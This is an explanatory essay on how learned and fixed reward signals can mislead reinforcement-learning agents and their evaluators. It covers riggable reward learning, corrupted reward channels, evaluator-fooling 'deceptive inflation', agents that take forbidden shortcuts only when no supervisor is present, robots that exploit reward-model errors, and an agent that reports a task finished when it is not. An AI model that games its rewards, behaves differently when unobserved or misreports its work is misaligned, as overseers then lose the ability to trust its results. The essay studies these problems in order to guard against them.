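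Suppose there are two teachers. Ann always says "gems" and Ben always says "shells", whatever the designers want, and the agent adopts the first rule it hears. An agent that has learned the teachers' habits asks Ann and collects gems, which earns it 10 by its own labels. But the designers want gems only half the time, so its expected reward by the task criterion is 5. It would get the same expected reward by collecting gems without asking either teacher.

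Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, set out a general framework for such cases. Let h be the complete record of an agent's actions and observations in one run. A learning process is a rule that gives each candidate reward function R a probability, P(R | h), based on that record. The value of a policy π is

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R(h).

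The record h affects V in two ways. R(h) scores what the agent did, and P(R | h) sets how much weight each reward function gets. An agent can therefore raise V by doing better under a given reward function or by raising the probability of a reward function that gives a higher score.

A learning process is riggable if the agent's policy can change the average reward function it should expect to end up with. When there are only two candidates, this means the policy can change the probability of each. The process in the example is riggable because asking Ann makes the gem rule certain and asking Ben rules it out. It would be unriggable only if the gem rule had the same probability whatever the agent planned to do, and the agent also couldn't shift the odds later in the run, after it had seen more.

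A process is uninfluenceable if the labels depend only on facts that the agent's actions can't change. Each possible world μ then has its own probabilities for the reward functions, and the agent's labels follow from what it has learned about which world it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

The agent's choices can affect how much it finds out, but not what the answer is. Any other process is influenceable.

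| How Ann and Ben answer | Chance of the gem rule after asking Ann | After asking Ben | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| They always agree, and each answer is equally likely | ½ | ½ | Uninfluenceable and unriggable |
| Each tosses a separate coin | ½ | ½ | Influenceable but unriggable |
| Ann always says "gems", Ben always says "shells" | 1 | 0 | Influenceable and riggable |

The agent turns answers into labels the same way in every row, so a designer can't tell from the agent's code alone whether a process is riggable. Riggability also depends on how the teachers behave and what the agent knows about them. With separate coins, the process would become riggable if the agent could overhear Ann's answer before choosing whom to ask.

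Separate coins make the process influenceable. Suppose Ann's coin lands on "gems" and Ben's lands on "shells". In this world, asking Ann always leads to the gem rule and asking Ben always leads to the shell rule. The right rule therefore depends on which teacher the agent asks, so it isn't a fact about the world.

The first row doesn't guarantee that the labels are right, because Ann and Ben could agree and both be wrong about what the designers want. The honest process with an expected reward of 7 requires their shared answer to be both true and beyond the agent's control.

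### Is it enough to be unriggable?

Armstrong and colleagues show that an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In their example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it gets a reward if the other side wins. Each reward function still has a probability of ½, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap and plays to lose.

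Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the converse holds only in a limited sense. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable equivalent, defined over a large enough set of possible worlds. Under both processes, the agent receives the same observations with the same probabilities and has the same best policy.

The equivalent process may use reward functions that nobody proposed. Let G be the gem rule and S the shell rule, and suppose Ann and Ben toss separate coins. One equivalent process uses 1.5G − 0.5S if both would say "gems", 1.5S − 0.5G if both would say "shells", and 0.5G + 0.5S if they would disagree. When Ann says "gems", Ben is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the expected reward function is the average of 1.5G − 0.5S and 0.5G + 0.5S, which is G. The agent therefore behaves as if it were learning a fact about the world, but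 its designers may not care about that fact.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent maximising V under an unriggable process never chooses a policy when another is certain to do better under every candidate reward function. This isn't guaranteed under a riggable process. If asking Ann reduced the agent's score by 3 under both rules, the agent would still ask her, because 10 − 3 is more than the 4 it could earn after asking Ben. Yet asking Ben and then collecting gems would score 3 more under either rule.

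### Banker or doctor?

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas in a 4×3 gridworld where the agent has to ask a parent whether it should become a banker or a doctor. Money is one square north and is worth 10 under the banker rule. A stethoscope is one square south and is worth 1 under the doctor rule. The father is one square west, the mother is two squares east, and each turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The agent adopts the answer of the first parent it reaches, and until then each rule has a weight of one half.

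The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct. They compared the standard agent with a "counterfactual" agent, whose labels are whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her. Both agents used Q-learning, with 1,000 runs for each setting.

| Parents' answers | What the standard agent learns to do | Its reward by its own labels | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
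|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is random and independent | Ask the father and do as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They always agree, at random | Ask the father and do as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent's training has already shown what the mother will say, but only asking her can make the banker rule official, so the agent makes a pointless trip to ask. In the second row, it avoids asking because an answer would remove the half-weight that the banker rule still has. In the third row, the process is unriggable, but the agent asks the father just because he is closer, and so loses more than half its true reward.

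The experiment mainly confirms that Q-learning finds the policies the arithmetic predicts. The true rewards also depend on the decision to treat the mother's answer as correct. The parents' answers are random and independent, so nothing in the gridworld makes her a better authority than the father.

Armstrong and colleagues explain the counterfactual remedy with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago has an uninfluenceable process. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the contents itself. The remedy is to refer instead to what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still write in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from this about what would otherwise have been there.

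Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process that people can modify while the agent is running to be riggable, so designers who want an unriggable process must settle a great deal in advance, including the definitions of "asking" and "parent". But designers often use learned labels because they couldn't specify everything in advance, and they may reasonably accept some risk of rigging in exchange for the chance to correct mistakes. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether an "almost unriggable" process could be a good compromise.

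The counterfactual method is also harder to apply when people's preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models settings in which an AI system's actions can alter a person's reward function. The same person may then score the same event differently at different times. If we rely on what the person would have said without the agent, we favour the preferences they would have had without it, and we need to justify that choice.

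### When the reward signal is false

An agent can also be misled about a reward function that never changes. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied agents that see a possibly false report of the true reward. If r(s) is the true reward in state s, the agent observes

r̂(s) = C_s(r(s)),

where C_s describes how that state distorts the report. One of their examples is a house robot whose faulty sensor shows the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower. Ordinary noise averages out over many visits, but this error is the same every time.

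"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves a no-free-lunch theorem about regret, which is how much less true reward an agent earns than the best policy for its world. If every combination of true rewards and distortions is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. So no learning method can offer much protection unless the designers assume something about the distortions.

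The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. With rewards between 0 and 1, the mirror world replaces every true reward r with 1 − r and adjusts the distortions so that the agent observes exactly the same numbers, which means it has to behave the same way in both. If it earns a true total of 80 over 100 steps in one world, it earns 20 in the other. As far as the robot can tell, either the shower reading or the reading it gets for baking a cake could be false.

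A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each possible world and updates these probabilities as it observes more. Everitt and colleagues considered a Bayesian agent that tries to maximise true reward and treats observed reward only as evidence about it. They made the problem easier by limiting the number of corrupt states, making high rewards common and letting the agent reach any state and stay there.

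Even so, in some sets of possible worlds this agent does almost as badly as possible. With ten states that might be corrupt, its worst-case regret approaches 0.9 per step, out of a maximum of 1. After exploring, it settles in the state whose reading seems the best sign of high true reward. In another possible world with identical readings, that state is corrupt and has the lowest true reward. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, however long it stays there.

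This is a worst-case result. If the agent's initial probabilities were accurate, it would do as well on average as the evidence allowed. But designers may have no good basis for those probabilities, and training can lead an agent to exactly the states where the readings are too high.

### Asking from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so if the state distorts its own reward report, the agent has no other report to check it against. Everitt and colleagues proposed decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can receive reports about the rewards of other states.

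Suppose two squares each have a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them distorts reports. An ordinary agent observes 0 on the left square and 1 on the right. Both readings may be correct, but the true rewards could also both be 0 (if the right square distorts its report) or both be 1 (if the left one does). Now suppose each square reports to the agent on both squares, and both reports give 0 for the left and 1 for the right. These must be the true rewards, because otherwise both squares would be distorting reports.

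More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward as long as it can get reports on each state from a known safe state or from more than 2q states. With q = 2, reports from five states are enough, because at least three must be correct and the agent can go with the majority. For example, a robot could ask about the shower from the kitchen or the lab.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) applies a similar idea to actions. The agent asks for feedback on an action that it samples separately from the one it takes. If the action it takes inflates the feedback, this raises the rating of whichever action the agent asked about, so the action that caused the inflation gains no special advantage.

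If no outside reports are available, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilisation, or choosing at random among all states with high observed reward instead of always going to the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and the easy conditions above hold, the average regret is at most about 0.06 per step. Quantilisation works only if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

The guarantee for decoupled feedback assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it receives a report, not on which state the report describes. This assumption fits a faulty sensor but not a teacher who misjudges the shower wherever the robot asks her about it, because a majority vote can't correct a mistake that all her reports share.

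### When the teacher makes an honest mistake

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Evaluators watched videos of its attempts and sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked as if it had grasped it. The evaluators were mistaken about what had happened, though they were right to value grasping and nobody had tampered with their feedback.

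In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what agents learn from evaluators who see only part of what happens. If the learning method ignores this limitation, the agent learns to maximise the return that evaluators believe they are seeing. Let G be the true return of an attempt and G_obs the return the evaluator believes it has. The overestimation error is G_obs − G, or 0 if that is negative. The underestimation error is the same with the two returns swapped. If a grasp is worth 1 and an imitation that the evaluator mistakes for a grasp is worth 0, the imitation has an overestimation error of 1.

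They assume that each state always produces the same observation, and consider an agent that is optimal by the evaluators' feedback but not by the true return. They prove that, compared with a truly optimal agent that the feedback ranks lower, this agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. In deceptive inflation, the agent looks better to the evaluators, and they overestimate its return by more on average. In overjustification, the evaluators underestimate the agent's return by less on average, but the agent earns less true return. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in too much detail, leaving no time to discuss next steps. Neither definition requires the agent to intend to mislead anyone.

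Lang and Forré propose to fix this by attributing feedback to what the evaluator believed had happened. If she gave the hand a positive score because she thought it had grasped the ball, the agent should learn that grasping is good and learn nothing about hovering in front of the ball.

In this model, an evaluator scores an attempt by its features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. If b_i is how strongly she believes feature i is present and w_i is how much she values it, her feedback is Σ b_i w_i. The true return is Σ f_i w_i, where f_i is the actual value of feature i. A learner that knows her beliefs can work out the weights from her feedback, then apply them to the actual features.

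This doesn't always determine every weight. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator judges code samples and fails to notice a security flaw in one of them. If she never believes that she is looking at a flaw, the weight she gives to flaws never affects her feedback, so her feedback is equally consistent with hating flaws and liking them.

Adding one sample with a flaw that she does notice solves the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she gives 1 to the sample whose flaw she missed, believing it is valid code with no flaw, and −3 to a valid sample with a flaw she noticed. These scores imply a weight of 1 for validity and −4 for a flaw. The learner can now correct her first score to −3, although she never realised her mistake. In general, the feedback determines the true return if the learner can build every possible combination of actual features by adding, subtracting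 and scaling the combinations that the evaluator believed she saw.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) gives a gridworld example of the same principle. Two simulated people want a robot to reach the same goal, but only one believes the robot can move through walls, so they prefer different partial routes. The paper's method recovers the same reward function from both sets of choices.

The main difficulty is finding out what evaluators believe. Lang and Forré think that knowing this exactly is unrealistic, so they also study models of those beliefs broad enough to include the true ones without identifying them. Their work is theoretical, and they only propose a way to build such a model from a large AI model. In a small test by Lang and colleagues, taking a simulated evaluator's beliefs into account produced the best policy in three of four cases, while ignoring them failed in all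 four. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case didn't fully determine the true return.

### Is a fixed oracle safer?

An agent can't distort a success oracle through learning, because the oracle is a fixed rule that doesn't learn. But the rule still needs information about the world, and some physical system has to apply it and deliver the result.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, separate these routes with causal diagrams, in which an arrow means that one thing can affect another. An agent can gain reward by interfering with something only if a chain of arrows runs from the agent's actions, through that thing, to the reward. Even then, the agent may have no incentive to interfere, because the effect could be too weak to matter or could lower the reward.

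The running example is a gridworld in which an agent gets a reward for each diamond in a goal area and a penalty for each rock. To do the task, the agent must be able to affect the reward by moving the diamonds. Problems arise when it can also affect the reward in other ways, such as by changing the reward rule's information about the diamonds without moving them. The block-pushing robot did something similar when it hid the hole from its camera, although that camera controlled the off switch, not the reward.

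| What the agent might affect | Fixed oracle | Learned labels |
|---|---|---|
| The feedback that trains the rule | No route | Possible, unless the learning process is uninfluenceable |
| The information the rule receives | Possible | Possible |
| The stored rule or the signal it sends | Possible if the agent's actions can reach it | Possible if the agent's actions can reach it |

A fixed oracle therefore blocks only one route to distortion. It may also make the remaining errors last longer, since later feedback can correct a learned label but not a rule that nobody revises. An agent can exploit a badly written rule even if every sensor works perfectly. Everitt and colleagues don't count this as reward tampering, because the agent doesn't change the reward process.

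Designers often revise a hand-written rule after watching an agent, which can again let the agent influence the rule through feedback. If they revise it during a run and the agent's later reward depends on the new version, the agent may gain by behaving in ways that lead to an easier rule. If they instead revise it after the run and train a new agent from scratch, the old agent has nothing to gain from the change.

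## What does a good score from an oracle show about an agent?

An oracle's score can mislead even when no agent can tamper with the oracle. The score depends on which situations the designers test, how they define success and how often the oracle is wrong.

### Two goals with the same score

Suppose a gridworld has one green tile, always in the top right corner, and the oracle counts an attempt as a success if the agent reaches the tile. An agent that has learned to reach green and an agent that has learned to go to the top right corner will both score 100%, even over 1,000 tests.

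More tests of this kind can't distinguish the two goals. If the designer starts out thinking the goals equally likely, each test multiplies the odds by the ratio of the result's probability under one goal to its probability under the other. Success was certain under both goals, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay even. Statisticians say that the goals are not identifiable from these tests. A single test with the green tile somewhere else would distinguish them.

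An agent that heads for any coloured tile would also pass that test if the green tile were the only coloured one. Adding a red tile would check for this, but each new layout rules out only the goals that would lead to a different result on it, so the designer has to think of the alternative first. Brown and Young's maze agents, for example, could share a final goal and still prefer different objects in mazes where that goal was absent.

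Random layouts help only if enough of them place the tile away from the corner. If one layout in 1,000 does, 100 random tests have about a 10% chance of including one. Even over many tests, an agent that always goes to the corner would score about 99.9%. The designer would learn more from a separate score for the layouts where the two goals lead to different squares.

The same problem arises with real robots. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) estimates a robot's progress with a model that takes in video and text. The model is given the recording so far and the instruction, and is asked whether the robot has completed the task. The estimate is the log of the probability it assigns to the answer "True". Researchers often test such estimates by checking whether they rise during a successful attempt. But an estimate that tracked only elapsed time would pass this test perfectly,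 whatever the instruction, because progress increases with time in recordings of successes.

Chen and colleagues therefore also paired recordings with the wrong instructions. Over 150 successful attempts, the average log probability was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with a wrong one. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 19% and 0.6%, so the estimate does depend on the instruction.

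In another test, they scored recordings of 20 tasks under all 20 instructions and rescaled the scores to add up to 1 for each recording and for each instruction. The correct pairing received an average share of 0.42 with their method and 0.15 with Robometer, a trained reward model, compared with 0.05 for guessing. The two methods were much closer in the test of whether estimates rise over time, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.86.

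### A score the agent never sees

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents eight small worlds, an early collection of safety tests for reinforcement-learning agents. The agent trains on a reward function, and the researchers score it with a performance function that is hidden from the agent. In one world, a supervisor is present for about half of the attempts. The agent can take a short cut across a tile that the performance function always penalizes but the reward function penalizes only when the supervisor is present.

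An agent that takes the shortcut whenever the supervisor is away gets a high reward but a lower performance score. Someone who saw only the reward would miss the problem. Leike and colleagues tested two standard deep-learning agents, and neither solved the set of worlds satisfactorily.

If the supervisor had been present in every test, the reward and performance functions would have agreed. Even with the performance function hidden from the agent, the researchers couldn't then have told an agent that always avoids the green tile from one that avoids it only when supervised. A hidden performance function can also influence the agent indirectly. If designers train many agents and keep the one with the best hidden score, they are using the performance function as a fitness function and may select an agent that exploits the function's flaws.

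*OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar precaution with language models that control simulated robots by writing and running programs. The agent has no access to the success rule or its result, so it must decide for itself when it has finished. One rival system in the comparison could check the rule while it worked, so it could keep trying until the rule was satisfied, which is easier than judging success from camera images.

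On LIBERO-PRO, a set of robot tasks with altered positions and instructions, Chu and colleagues report a success rate of 87.0% for their system without access to the rule, compared with 82.4% for a rival that had access. They took the rival's score from the published paper, and the two systems used different language models and budgets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the rule.

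### What counts as success?

Suppose a robot has to put a block in a bowl, and a program checks at every step whether the block is there. The designers still have to decide how to turn these checks into one verdict. The table shows three invented attempts, each lasting six steps.

| Attempt | Is the block in the bowl? | Success at any step | Success for three steps in a row | Success at the end |
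|---|---|---|---|---|
| The block bounces out | No, yes, no, no, no, no | Yes | No | No |
| The robot later knocks the bowl over | No, yes, yes, yes, yes, no | Yes | Yes | No |
| The block arrives on the last step | No, no, no, no, no, yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The robot scores 3 out of 3 under the first definition and 1 out of 3 under each of the others. Counting success at any step can never give a lower score than the stricter definitions on the same attempts. It measures whether the robot ever reached the goal. That may be all the designers want to know, but a person who asked for the block in the bowl would probably care where it ended up.

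Chu and colleagues count an attempt as successful if the robot succeeds at any step, even if it later undoes the result. *SEES* (2026), which trains robots on household tasks in simulation, requires success for three steps in a row. Its system finds the stage of a long task that fails most often, and a language model writes a success rule for that stage. The robot then practises the stage and gets a reward of 1 the first time the rule holds for that long.

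*SEES* checked the generated rules against the simulator's official rules on 900 attempts at 18 kitchen tasks. The final verdicts matched on 95.9% of attempts. A rule that always returned "failure" would have matched on only about half, because the robot succeeded at such tasks about half the time.

The rules agreed on every attempt in 13 of the tasks, and in the other five, disagreement averaged about 15%. The comparison applied the three-step requirement to both kinds of rule, so it measures how well a language model can write the check, but not how much the score depends on requiring one step or three.

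Official rules can differ from the instructions. Chu and colleagues studied 413 failed attempts by their agent, which used the language model Claude Opus 5. In 79 of them, the agent had done what it took the instruction to mean, but the rule required something that wasn't in the instruction. In another 19, the rule contradicted the instruction.

| Instruction or task | What the agent did | What the rule required |
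|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | Pulled it out 62 to 136 mm, stopping before it hit a bottle | More than 140 mm |
| Put a bottle on a wine rack | Laid it along a groove so that it wouldn't roll | The base of the bottle in a 22 mm band at the foot of the rack |
| Put the left moka pot on the stove | Put the left pot within 1.2 mm of the burner's centre | The other pot on the stove |
| Put a mug in a slot | Had a mug 100 mm wide | The mug in a slot 55 mm wide |

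On LIBERO-PRO, these two causes account for 59 of the 104 failures. If all 59 had counted as successes, the agent's score would have risen from 87.0% to 94.4%. This is an upper estimate because some of the unstated requirements were reasonable and Chu and colleagues weren't sure how to classify five of the attempts. They also examined only attempts scored as failures, so they couldn't find failures that the rules had accepted as successes.

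Demonstrations can teach a robot requirements that the instruction leaves out. When Chu and colleagues replayed 50 demonstrations of the drawer task, the drawer ended up open a median of 156 mm out of a possible 160. A robot trained to copy them would usually pass the 140 mm threshold even if the threshold wasn't in its instruction, so its score would partly reflect familiarity with the benchmark's conventions. In the wine-rack task, though, only 25 of the 50 demonstrations satisfied the rules at the end.

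An agent's own assessment of its success isn't necessarily a better measure than the oracle's score. In one attempt, an agent had to put alphabet soup and cream cheese in a basket. It picked up a can of tomatoes or tomato sauce by mistake, checked that both objects were in the basket, and reported that it had finished. The oracle correctly counted this as a failure.

### Errors and rare successes

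Even with a good definition, an oracle may make mistakes. Let p be the true success rate. The false-negative rate, a, is the proportion of real successes that the oracle rejects, and the false-positive rate, b, is the proportion of failures that it accepts. The observed success rate is then

q = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

The observed success rate counts both the successes the oracle accepts and the failures it accepts. Suppose an agent succeeds on 2% of attempts, and the oracle rejects 5% of successes and accepts 5% of failures. In 1,000 attempts, the oracle accepts 19 of the 20 successes and 49 of the 980 failures. The observed success rate is therefore 6.8%, but only 19 of the 68 reported successes, or 28%, are real.

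The same oracle is much more reliable when the agent is better at the task:

| True success rate | Observed success rate | Proportion of reported successes that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.8% | 28% |
| 10% | 14% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% | 95% |
| 90% | 86% | 99% |

An oracle that looks accurate in a test with equal numbers of successes and failures can mislead researchers looking for the first signs of a new ability.

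If the designers know both error rates, they can rearrange the formula to recover the true success rate:

p = (q − b) / (1 − a − b).

In the example, this gives (0.068 − 0.05) / 0.9 = 0.02. The correction estimates the overall success rate but doesn't identify which 19 of the 68 reported successes are real. It is also sensitive to errors in b when success is rare. If the designers thought b was 6% instead of 5%, they would calculate a success rate of 0.9%, less than half the true 2%.

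The denominator measures how informative the oracle is. If a and b add up to 1, the oracle accepts successes and failures at the same rate, so its verdicts carry no information and the formula divides by zero. If both are 40%, the denominator is 0.2 and the correction multiplies random variation in the observed rate by five. In a small sample, the corrected rate can be negative, for instance if the oracle in the first example accepts only 3 of 100 attempts.

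### Success detectors that learn

Outside simulators, researchers often have no exact state to check, so they use learned success detectors. Chen and colleagues tested theirs on 150 successful and 129 failed robot attempts. The better of their two versions scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 96.5% of the time. Robometer's trained detector did so 93.0% of the time.

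This measure, called ROC-AUC, shows how well a detector ranks attempts. It doesn't give a single pair of error rates, because these depend on the threshold, which is the lowest score that the designers count as a success. A higher threshold reduces false positives and increases false negatives. To apply the correction, designers have to choose a threshold and then measure a and b at that threshold.

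A detector's accuracy also depends on its training data. *SEES* compared two detectors on 243 attempts at individual stages of household tasks. One was a small network attached to the robot's own policy and trained on demonstrations marked with the moment of completion. The other was a general vision-language model that judged camera images without this training. The small network had a false-success rate of 3.3%, compared with 17.7% for the vision-language model. It also correctly identified which stage had failed first, or that none had, in 92% of the full tasks, compared with 45% for the vision-language model.

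The difference matters because the system uses the detector to decide which stage the robot should practise. *SEES* cautions that the comparison, which covered only two household tasks, doesn't establish a general weakness of vision-language models.

### When training changes the error rates

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, use the same correction during training. Their agents operate a desktop computer by clicking, typing, scrolling and dragging. At the end of each attempt, a vision-language model judges whether the agent has completed the task, using only the instruction and the final screenshot.

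They wrote 7,560 tasks for macOS, Windows and Linux and set aside a third of them to estimate the judge's error rates from attempts with known outcomes. If r̃ is the judge's verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure, the agent's reward is

r̂ = (r̃ − b) / (1 − a − b).

If a and b are both 5%, an accepted attempt earns about 1.056 and a rejected one about −0.056. Real successes then average 1 and real failures average 0, so the judge's mistakes cancel out over many attempts.

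Sumyk and Kosovan trained a separate agent for each operating system and tested it on a public benchmark. These are the success rates:

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on raw verdicts | Trained on corrected verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld (Linux) | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

The corrected reward did better on all three, but it isn't obvious why. If a and b are constant, the correction only stretches and shifts the reward. Ignoring discounting, both versions then rank any two policies in the same order, so an agent that gains by fooling the judge under one also gains under the other. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that such changes shouldn't matter on average to methods like PPO, although the scale of the reward can affect training in practice. This scale effect may explain the extra gain, or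 some of the gain may be chance variation between training runs.

The correction also assumes that training doesn't change the error rates. But a false-positive rate is an average over different kinds of failure, and training can change the mix. Suppose a judge always accepts failures that look like successes, such as a file saved in the wrong folder with a "saved" message on the screen, and always rejects other failures. At first, 5% of failures are look-alikes, so the false-positive rate b is 5%. The agent gets the same reward for a look-alike as for a real success, so if look-alikes are easier to produce, training will make them more common.

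Suppose that after training the agent really succeeds on 10% of attempts and half of its failures are look-alikes. The judge still rejects 5% of real successes, so it accepts 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 54.5% of all attempts. Correcting this with the old error rates gives a success rate of (0.545 − 0.05) / 0.9 = 55%, when the true rate is 10%. The designers would see what looked like strong progress, though the agent had mostly learned to produce look-alikes.

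Measuring the errors again on the trained agent's attempts would fix the estimate. The new false-positive rate is 50%, and (0.545 − 0.5) / 0.45 gives the correct 10%. Remeasuring wouldn't change the agent's incentive, because the agent would still earn as much for a look-alike as for a success.

Sumyk and Kosovan name changing error rates as a limitation but don't measure them. There is some evidence from robotics that the danger is real. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that robots trained on rewards from leading general-purpose models quickly found behaviour that exploited the models' mistakes about what was happening. The robots got high predicted rewards without completing the task.

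This is also a reason to be cautious about the 95.9% agreement between generated and official rules in *SEES*. The attempts in that comparison came from a robot policy that hadn't yet trained on the generated rules. Training on them would reward attempts that satisfy a generated rule even when they fail the official one, so agreement could be lower afterwards.

### Grading a reward against its own source

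Researchers often test a learned reward by comparing it with a hand-written one that also supplied the training answers. In the flight experiments by Bewley and colleagues, the same function determined the simulated teacher's preferences and later scored the agents. This test is circular, but it is still useful because it can show whether the learning method can recover a known rule from indirect evidence.

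If G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of two attempts, Bewley and colleagues model the probability that the teacher prefers the second as

P = 1 / (1 + exp((G₁ − G₂) / β)),

where β sets how random the teacher's answers are. Only the difference between the totals matters. If both attempts last 20 steps, adding 1 to the reward at every step raises both totals by 20 and leaves the preference unchanged. A learned reward can therefore match every answer without matching the original numbers, so it makes more sense to compare how the two functions rank attempts, or how well agents do when they train on each.

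A good score from an oracle shows that the method works when the teacher's answers fit the model, but not that the original rule was right. In Hungry-Thirsty, for example, Participant 25's reward from Booth and colleagues' study keeps the agent at the water. If the teacher used that reward, a method that recovered it perfectly would get a perfect score even though the agent would stay hungry.

Researchers need this circularity in toy studies because it lets them find the source of a failure. If a person gives the answers and the agent does badly, they may not know whether the problem was inconsistent answers or the way the method interpreted them. If a program gives the answers, they know the true rule and can vary the number of answers and the rate of mistakes separately. A method that fails with error-free answers from a known rule is unlikely to do better with people, though success doesn't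 guarantee that it will work with them.

The training answers in *SOLE-R1* show how the choices in a hand-written formula can carry over into a learned reward. Schroeder and colleagues train a model to estimate a robot's progress from video. For simulated recordings, they calculate the correct answers from

y = (1 − β) × (distance from gripper to object) + β × (distance from object to its goal),

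where β is a weight between 0 and 1 that they tune for each task. They then rescale each recording so that the moment with the largest y has a progress of 0 and the moment with the smallest has a progress of 1. Taken literally, this gives full progress to the closest moment of every recording, even if the robot never finishes the task. A model that reproduced the formula exactly would repeat this error, and a test against the same formula would count it as correct.

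Schroeder and colleagues have no exact distances for real recordings, so they measure progress by time instead, and the middle frame of a successful attempt counts as half the progress. A model trained on these values could do well on a test of time order just by tracking elapsed time. They therefore include sections of video played backwards, in which progress falls, so that the model can't do well in training just by counting frames.

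A less circular test trains the agent on the learned reward and scores it with a separate measure. Schroeder and colleagues trained robots from random behaviour using only the model's estimates. They report success on 24 of 40 tasks that the model had not seen before, compared with fewer than 10 for strong rival models. Copying the formula accurately would not have produced this result unless maximising the formula also led robots to complete the tasks.

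*SEES* similarly has its robots practise with generated success rules but uses the official rules for the final scores on complete household tasks. After three rounds of practice, success on 16 kinds of task that the robots hadn't trained on rose from 4.7% to 6.1% with one robot model and from 4.2% to 7.1% with another. These gains are small, but they can't come merely from robots learning to exploit errors in the generated rules.

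### Faulty tests in a coding benchmark

Much larger benchmarks also use hand-written tests to define success. SWE-bench Pro gives AI systems problems from real software projects and runs tests on the code they submit. In July 2026 OpenAI audited the benchmark and found faulty tests. OpenAI estimated how common they are, but it develops models that compete on such benchmarks, so an independent count would be useful.

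A coding test can go wrong in the same ways as a robot's success rule. It may reject a correct solution because it checks for a detail the task description never mentioned, like the 140 mm threshold for the drawer, or it may accept code that solves only part of the problem. These errors recur every time the task is attempted, so they don't average out over repeated attempts. If the tests for a tenth of the tasks reject every correct solution, a system that solves every problem will score 90%. A system that scores 95% must have passed some of those tests with code that doesn't solve the problem as described.

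## When can an agent's own notion of success be trusted?

An outside test can be wrong about an agent, and the agent's own critic or internal reward model offers another measure of success. It produces a number in every state, including states that nobody considered when writing an oracle. Whether to trust that number depends on where the labels came from and on whether the agent's ranking matches the task criterion, both in cases where people know the right answer and in new cases. It also depends on whether the match survives further learning, or a hard search for whatever the agent ranks highest.

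The answer can differ between agents, as it does for two from earlier experiments. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent had fixed labels, while Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent learned its labels from a caregiver.

| Question | CoinRun agent | Caregiver's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the labels come from? | A rule that rewards only the coin | A network that predicts the caregiver's rewards |
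| Does the ranking match in known cases? | Yes, while the coin is at the end of the level | Yes, if the network had enough data |
| Does it match in new cases? | No, the critic values the end wall with or without a coin | Yes, on grids with more blocks |
| Does the match survive further learning? | Training with moved coins should improve it, because the rule is still right | Not with too little data: internal reward rose while the agent reached fewer goals |

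A designer who checked only the known cases would have approved the CoinRun agent.

A tester with an oracle can check an agent on known cases, but to draw conclusions about new cases, the tester has to assume something about how the agent makes decisions or examine its internals.

### A driving test for values

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) asked how few questions a person would need to verify that a robot shares her values. They compared such a set of questions to a driver's test, which one examiner can give to any number of candidates.

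Let R be the person's reward function. V\*(s) is the best return anyone could expect from state s under R, and V(s) is the return the robot's policy can expect, also under R. The robot is ε-value aligned if

V\*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε for every state s.

Exact alignment means ε = 0. In the five-cell corridor, a robot that always pauses for one step in cell 3 earns 0.9 from there instead of 1. It loses less from the other cells, so it is 0.1-value aligned. The definition applies the person's standard to what the robot does, and the robot's own numbers can be quite different from hers.

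The exact test assumes that the robot is rational, meaning that it takes only actions that are best under some reward function of its own. It also assumes that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same features, such as the colours of the squares.

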